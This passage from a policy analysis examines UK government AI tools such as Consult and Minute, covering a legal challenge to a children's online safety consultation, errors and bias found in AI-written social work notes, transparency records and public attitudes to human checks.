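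Craig's worry is more persuasive for decisions about individuals, where the Tameside duty may be the only check on a bad risk score. People who respond to a consultation are already protected by the fourth *Gunning* principle, and courts generally judge for themselves whether a procedure was fair. The deaf children's charity could rely on *Gunning* because it knows which point went missing. A claimant who could not identify a lost response could instead use the Tameside duty, by showing that the department had no good reason to trust the summary. None of the three judgments involved AI, so Huq is proposing an extension of the law.

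### The challenge to "Growing up in the online world"

In spring 2026 two fathers, Harry Amies and Pete Montgomery, threatened a judicial review of a consultation that Consult helped to analyse. DSIT had opened the consultation, "Growing up in the online world", on 2 March to ask about age limits on social media and other ways of protecting children online. Amies belongs to the campaign group Unplug.Scot, and City AM's *Starmer targets social media giants as Kendall faces AI legal threat* reports that a second group, Generation Alpha, was preparing to go to court.

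Their first argument was about privacy. A market research company, Savanta, ran the separate surveys for parents and for children. Before starting, people had to accept its privacy policy, which allowed it to share personal data with companies including Meta, Google and LinkedIn. The fathers' solicitor called this a "remarkable and unlawful decision", according to GB News' *Keir Starmer's social media ban plans could be derailed*. He argued that it created an unfair barrier for parents whose children had been harmed online. DSIT's own privacy notice rules out selling respondents' data or sharing it for marketing, but Savanta's policy was a separate document. This argument is about who felt able to respond, so it would apply equally if officials had read every answer themselves.

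The campaigners' lawyers said that using AI to summarise responses created conflicts of interest and risked bias (MLex, *UK tech minister could face challenge over AI use*, 13 April 2026). According to City AM, the supposed conflict was that the government's AI systems would run on Microsoft and Amazon infrastructure and could use models from Meta, Google and X, companies that the new rules might restrict.

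This is a serious worry, but it needs more evidence. Building the underlying model does not in itself give a company control over how Consult sorts responses. The only model listed in Consult's 2025 record is OpenAI's GPT-4o, and DSIT states there that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft can see the responses or train models on them. OpenAI did have an interest in the consultation, which covered age limits on AI chatbots. To support their argument, the campaigners would need to show that a model plays down criticism of its maker. i.AI could test this by running the same responses through models from several companies and comparing the results.

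Ministers said little about the AI argument in public. DSIT's consultation document, *Growing up in the online world*, had told respondents that AI might analyse and summarise their answers. On 18 May the minister Kanishka Narayan promised that the department would analyse and summarise all responses and that ministers would consider them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). Two days later an MP raised concerns about AI analysis with Liz Kendall, then technology secretary. Kendall's answer, which Westminster Brief reproduces, covered the number of parents who had responded and the evidence from doctors, but not AI.

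The consultation closed on 26 May, and the government responded in two stages, in June and July. In its June summary, DSIT said it had used Consult and explained how. The first announcement was due 20 days after the consultation closed, so officials ran Consult early, on roughly the first 12,000 responses, and used the themes from that run to help analyse the full set. The main questionnaire drew 24,534 responses, about half of them after the early run.

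DSIT took precautions against missing new points in the second half. Consult flagged late responses and those with a lot of evidence, and officials directly reviewed new, evidence-rich responses that fitted no existing theme. They also read all 279 individual emails, many from charities and companies. They sometimes reported a point that only one respondent had made. DSIT gives the effect of a policy on disabled children as an example of the kind of point it wanted to keep.

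This is close to what the law would require for the deaf children's charity, at least if the charity had sent an email. The parent of a deaf teenager who made the same point in two plain sentences on the questionnaire would have had less protection. If Consult had filed that answer under "social connection", officials would have had no particular reason to read it, because it would already have had a theme and contained little evidence.

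## Do human checks and disclosure keep officials accountable?

Officials remain responsible for how they use Consult's themes or Minute's notes. Their ability to meet that responsibility depends on how well they check the output, which hardly anyone has measured. Disclosure has improved a good deal, because central government must now publish records of many of its AI tools. But the records describe how a tool should work, not its mistakes, and someone harmed by a mistake may never learn that AI was involved.

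### Social workers and their AI notes

Meeting notes ought to be easier to check than Consult's labels, because the person checking them was usually at the meeting. The Scottish officials who reviewed Consult's labels were reading unfamiliar responses, and took a median of 23 seconds over each. The most useful evidence on how people check AI meeting notes in practice comes from social work, where AI transcription has spread quickly. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one such product in 2025.

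Imogen Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which published a study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 local authorities, mostly with social workers who used the tools, and the rest with managers and outside experts. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the results at a webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

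Most of the social workers liked the tools. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, though others saved only two or three minutes here and there. A few said they could work roughly a nine-to-five day for the first time in years. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type.

Even the enthusiasts had found errors, some of them serious. One AI-generated record described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned. The social worker noticed and removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Other records contained the wrong names, or details about the weather and someone's pets when the important point was that a child's parents were having intense arguments at home. One social worker described her tool's language about children as "horrific".

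The interviewees varied greatly in how carefully they checked drafts. Some went through each draft line by line and saved no time. Others skimmed it for two minutes, looking for glaring errors, and pasted it into the case system. Nobody thought that errors had slipped into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. The interviewees may have been unusually careful, but it is at least as likely that reviewers are poor judges of what they have missed, in which case their confidence is weak evidence that the checks work.

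The study does not establish how common the errors are, because it relies on interviews and most councils' own evaluations focused on time saved. It also does not compare AI records with notes that social workers typed themselves, which contain mistakes too. Parker accepts that AI records may turn out to be as good as an overstretched social worker's, or better.

None of these errors should count against Minute without further evidence. Bruff named Magic Notes (a commercial product), Microsoft Copilot and tools from established social care suppliers. He mentioned Minute only as a separate government pilot, which the institute wants ministers to extend. A council in the study could also have been trying Minute, but he linked none of the errors to it. Still, Minute also uses a language model to write a summary from a transcript, so i.AI has good reason to look for the same faults.

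Some faults are almost impossible for a reviewer to catch. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) describes an experiment in which Sam Rickman used language models to write 30,000 summaries of real case notes and tested whether the summaries changed with the person's gender. Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women similarly, but Google's Gemma did not. In one pair of summaries based on the same notes, Mr Jones was "unable to access the community", while Mrs Jones could manage her daily activities despite her problems. A social worker who saw only Mrs Jones's summary might find nothing false in it. Detecting the bias requires comparing many such pairs, which the developer should do.

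Managers' checks can also obscure AI's part in a record. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that staff there must edit and take ownership of every note from Magic Notes. Managers then check that the records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. Making records personal is sensible, but a record is harder for a judge or a later social worker to assess if they can't tell that AI helped write it. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants it to be easier for decision-makers to identify AI's part in a record.

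### What the Minute trials measured

i.AI's published results for Minute are mainly about time. In early tests in central government, the tool cut the work of writing up a one-hour meeting by an hour, according to i.AI's page *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries*. The page described full quality assurance of that analysis as "forthcoming", and still did so in September 2026.

The pilot in 22 councils was much larger, and 52 councils had applied to take part. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* reports that some users said Minute had halved their note-taking time, and that one council estimated staff spent up to 90% less time recapping certain meetings. The association represents councils and helped to run the pilot. Transcribing a meeting cost about 50p. The councils gave Minute an average of 8.5 out of 10 when asked how likely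 they were to recommend it.

These results are good for an early version of a tool, but they are users' impressions and estimates, not error rates. The councils were using real case data, and the meetings included safeguarding reviews, where an invented sentence could do a lot of damage. i.AI has published detailed accuracy tests of Consult, so the lack of equivalent figures for Minute stands out. In June 2025 DSIT was asked in a parliamentary question to publish the trial's quality assurance data. In *Local Government*, Clark (2025), the minister who answered, promised a summary of the findings after the trial ended.

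The councils had to check for themselves that Minute was safe and lawful to use, which took 41% of them more than a month. i.AI had not yet completed standard security measures such as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Some councils required explicit consent for transcription, while others relied on a different legal basis. The Local Government Association calls these internal processes a bottleneck and wants a national framework with standard templates. That would spare councils a lot of duplicated work, but they would still need to know how often Minute makes mistakes before deciding how much checking to require.

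Minute's successor may fill this gap. The housing ministry (MHCLG) is developing Minute into Local Transcribe, a service for housing officers that it hopes to extend to other frontline services during 2027. According to MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), officers are to review any AI-generated text before it enters a case record. The ministry also plans continuous automated tests of transcription accuracy, summary quality and bias across protected characteristics, which could expose the problem with Mr and Mrs Jones.

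However, the tests will assess the drafts, not how well officers correct them. MHCLG will also track the time officers spend on case notes. If that time falls, the software may be producing better drafts, or officers may be reading them less carefully. The ministry wants about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year, which would give it enough reviewers to find out which explanation is right.

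### From voluntary to compulsory records

Public Law Project campaigned for compulsory transparency records because few public bodies published them voluntarily. People can hardly challenge how a tool affects them if they don't know it exists. The charity built a register to show how much the government was leaving out. It launched with 41 automated tools in February 2023 and had 55 by that October, according to Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). The government's own records numbered only seven in an early count.

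The charity has since won much of that argument. Central government bodies must now publish a record for any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public, subject to exemptions. The official total of published records had reached 59 by May 2025, when the government published Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, puts the total at 125 by spring 2026.

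Ministers present the system as a safeguard even where a private company owns the underlying model. Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament that suppliers must provide enough information for the records, with exemptions for commercial sensitivity, and that open code and published performance figures also help government to explain decisions. He put the number of records at "over 36", six months after officials had counted 59, so his answer about transparency presumably used an out-of-date figure. Open code and performance figures also explain less than he suggests. Anyone who reads Consult's prompts can see what i.AI asked the model to do, but not why the model put a particular response under a particular theme.

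The total also does not show what share of the government's tools the public can read about. Departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March that year. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* makes clear that the target excluded arm's-length bodies. The target also excluded any tools that departments had overlooked or adopted after March. An independent register like Public Law Project's is therefore still useful as a check on the official one.

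Councils have no such obligation. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to publish records. This matters for Minute because i.AI tested it mainly in councils. Even a central department could argue that it need not publish a record for a note-taking tool because the tool neither deals with the public nor influences decisions, though social workers' notes do influence decisions about families. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that councils register their use of transcription tools, so that people who rely on a care record can see that AI may have helped to write it.

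A published record also has to be kept up to date. Consult's was outdated, and would have misled anyone who checked it to find out whether the tool had handled their response.

In March 2026, the Government Digital Service evaluated whether the records increase public understanding and trust. It wrote in its roadmap that the work produced "insights" but did not describe them there. In June, the government's advisory panel on responsible AI spent much of a meeting discussing the records and how officials tell the public about AI, according to the service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel summary* (2026).

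### The dispute over suppliers

In June 2025 critics objected that Humphrey depended on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for artists' rights over AI training data, called for a public record of the tools' mistakes. The Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti warned of a repeat of the Horizon scandal, in which faults in the Post Office's accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of sub-postmasters. DSIT replied that using the technology did not limit the government's ability to regulate it, and said that the NHS both buys medicines and regulates them.

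The Horizon comparison fits Minute better than Consult. Prosecutors used Horizon's figures as evidence against individuals, who had great difficulty showing that the computer was wrong. Consult produces no evidence against anyone, but a false sentence from Minute in a social care record could end up before a family court. A parent would then have to dispute a document that a professional had apparently written and approved. One important difference from Horizon is that a social worker who was in the room can contradict the software, if they notice the error and still remember the conversation.

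DSIT's reply addresses a conflict of interest but does little to meet Newton-Rex's request. He wanted to know what had gone wrong, whereas the transparency records set out risks in advance. i.AI's evaluations of Consult provide some of this information by reporting how often reviewers changed the labels. There is nothing comparable for Minute, and neither tool has a public record of the errors that users correct in ordinary work.

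Open Rights Group returned to the question of dependence in September 2026, arguing that government is locking itself into agreements with a few large American companies and that open-source alternatives could be cheaper and safer. i.AI already follows some of this approach by building its tools inside government and releasing Minute's code. The councils in the pilot also seem to prefer less dependence on companies, since 41% wanted central government to host Minute in future and none chose a commercial host. But Minute still needs a language model, and if one of the same companies owns that model, i.AI has only reduced the dependence.

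### Who answers for a mistake?

The same Open Rights Group report, by the human rights scholar Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott, covers public-sector AI as a whole. According to Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, the report finds that AI leaves people "in the dark" about how officials make life-changing decisions, and that a court ruling against one system cannot fix the technology's wider problems. It also finds "minimal indication" that developers take account of data protection, equality and human rights law. That last claim is too sweeping for i.AI's tools. Councils in the Minute pilot completed data protection and equality assessments, and i.AI compared Consult's accuracy for disabled and non-disabled respondents, though whether that work was good enough is open to question.

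Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar view of redress eleven days later. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it says that no single body coordinates AI regulation and that the resulting gaps will leave some people without a remedy. It also objects that large technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. The committee wants an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government had not replied by the start of December.

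Suppose a tool like Minute adds a false statement to the notes of a housing interview, saying that the applicant has somewhere else to stay. The officer misses the error, and a colleague later relies on it to refuse help. The safeguards in Article 22C would probably not apply, because a person made the decision. The applicant could ask the council to correct the record, but only after finding out what it said. A claim under the Tameside duty would need a lawyer, and would depend on whether the council had made reasonable enquiries.

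The council would probably have to answer for the refusal. This helps the applicant, who can complain to one body without working out which piece of software failed. The committee objects that the council cannot repair the model. In the Minute pilot, councils had no formal contract with i.AI, and the Local Government Association acknowledges that using such an early tool placed more responsibility on individual councils. Parker similarly found social workers within councils taking full responsibility for risks that arise "upstream", in models they cannot test.

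Ministers usually answer that people still make the decisions. In April 2026, one told Parliament that decisions remain with ministers, but that answer concerned AI that helps officials identify when they have a duty to consult, so it was not a defence of Consult or Minute. The general principle has some value because it lets a housing applicant know whom to blame, but it does not help anyone find a false sentence.

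### What carers expect from a check

The public seems to care a great deal about whether someone checks AI-written notes. Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, ran an experiment with 1,127 carers in England, of whom 1,102 passed an attention check. About half looked after someone who had been through a social care needs assessment. All the carers read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an assessment at home. The researchers randomly varied how the social worker took notes: she typed them herself, corrected an AI summary of a recording, or used the AI summary without checking it.

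The carers then rated the fairness of the process in nine ways. The table gives some of the results as net agreement, the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

| Statement about the process | Typed notes | AI notes, checked | AI notes, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| Was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
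| Treated Alex as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

Removing the human check lowered the ratings sharply on almost every measure. Carers rated checked AI notes about as highly as typed ones on most measures, but significantly lower on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only necessary information. Jed Meers told the CELCIS webinar that checked AI notes had scored significantly higher than typed notes on information and transparency. In the published article, however, neither difference was statistically significant. Checked AI notes averaged 3.69 for information and 3.65 for transparency, against 3.66 and 3.63 for typed notes.

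The sample came from an online panel and does not represent the public, as Meers and colleagues acknowledge. The scenario also resembled Magic Notes more than anything i.AI has built. The carers judged either a proper check or none at all. Many real checks fall between the two, like the two-minute skim that some social workers described, and the experiment did not test how people would feel about those. Councils that assure residents "a human checks everything" may be relying on approval that people gave to a more thorough process.

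In written comments, the carers ranged from enthusiasts to people who rejected any use of AI in social care. A large group, whom the researchers call "cautious adopters", would accept the tools if there were a human check and clear consent. Many of them also thought the person being assessed should see the summary and be able to correct it. This idea deserves more attention, because Alex was at the meeting too and has more reason than a busy social worker to notice an invented remark. This check by the person assessed would not suit every case, since some records contain information that social workers must keep from that person, and some people would need help to read the summary.

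The Ada Lovelace Institute argues in *Measuring Up* that evaluators should test human oversight as well as the technology. MHCLG could do this fairly simply for Local Transcribe by recording mock interviews, putting known errors into the drafts and counting how many the officers found. It could vary the length of the draft and the time available, and compare officers' corrections with those of the people they had interviewed. Publishing the results, including the errors that everyone missed, would help councils decide how long a proper check takes.
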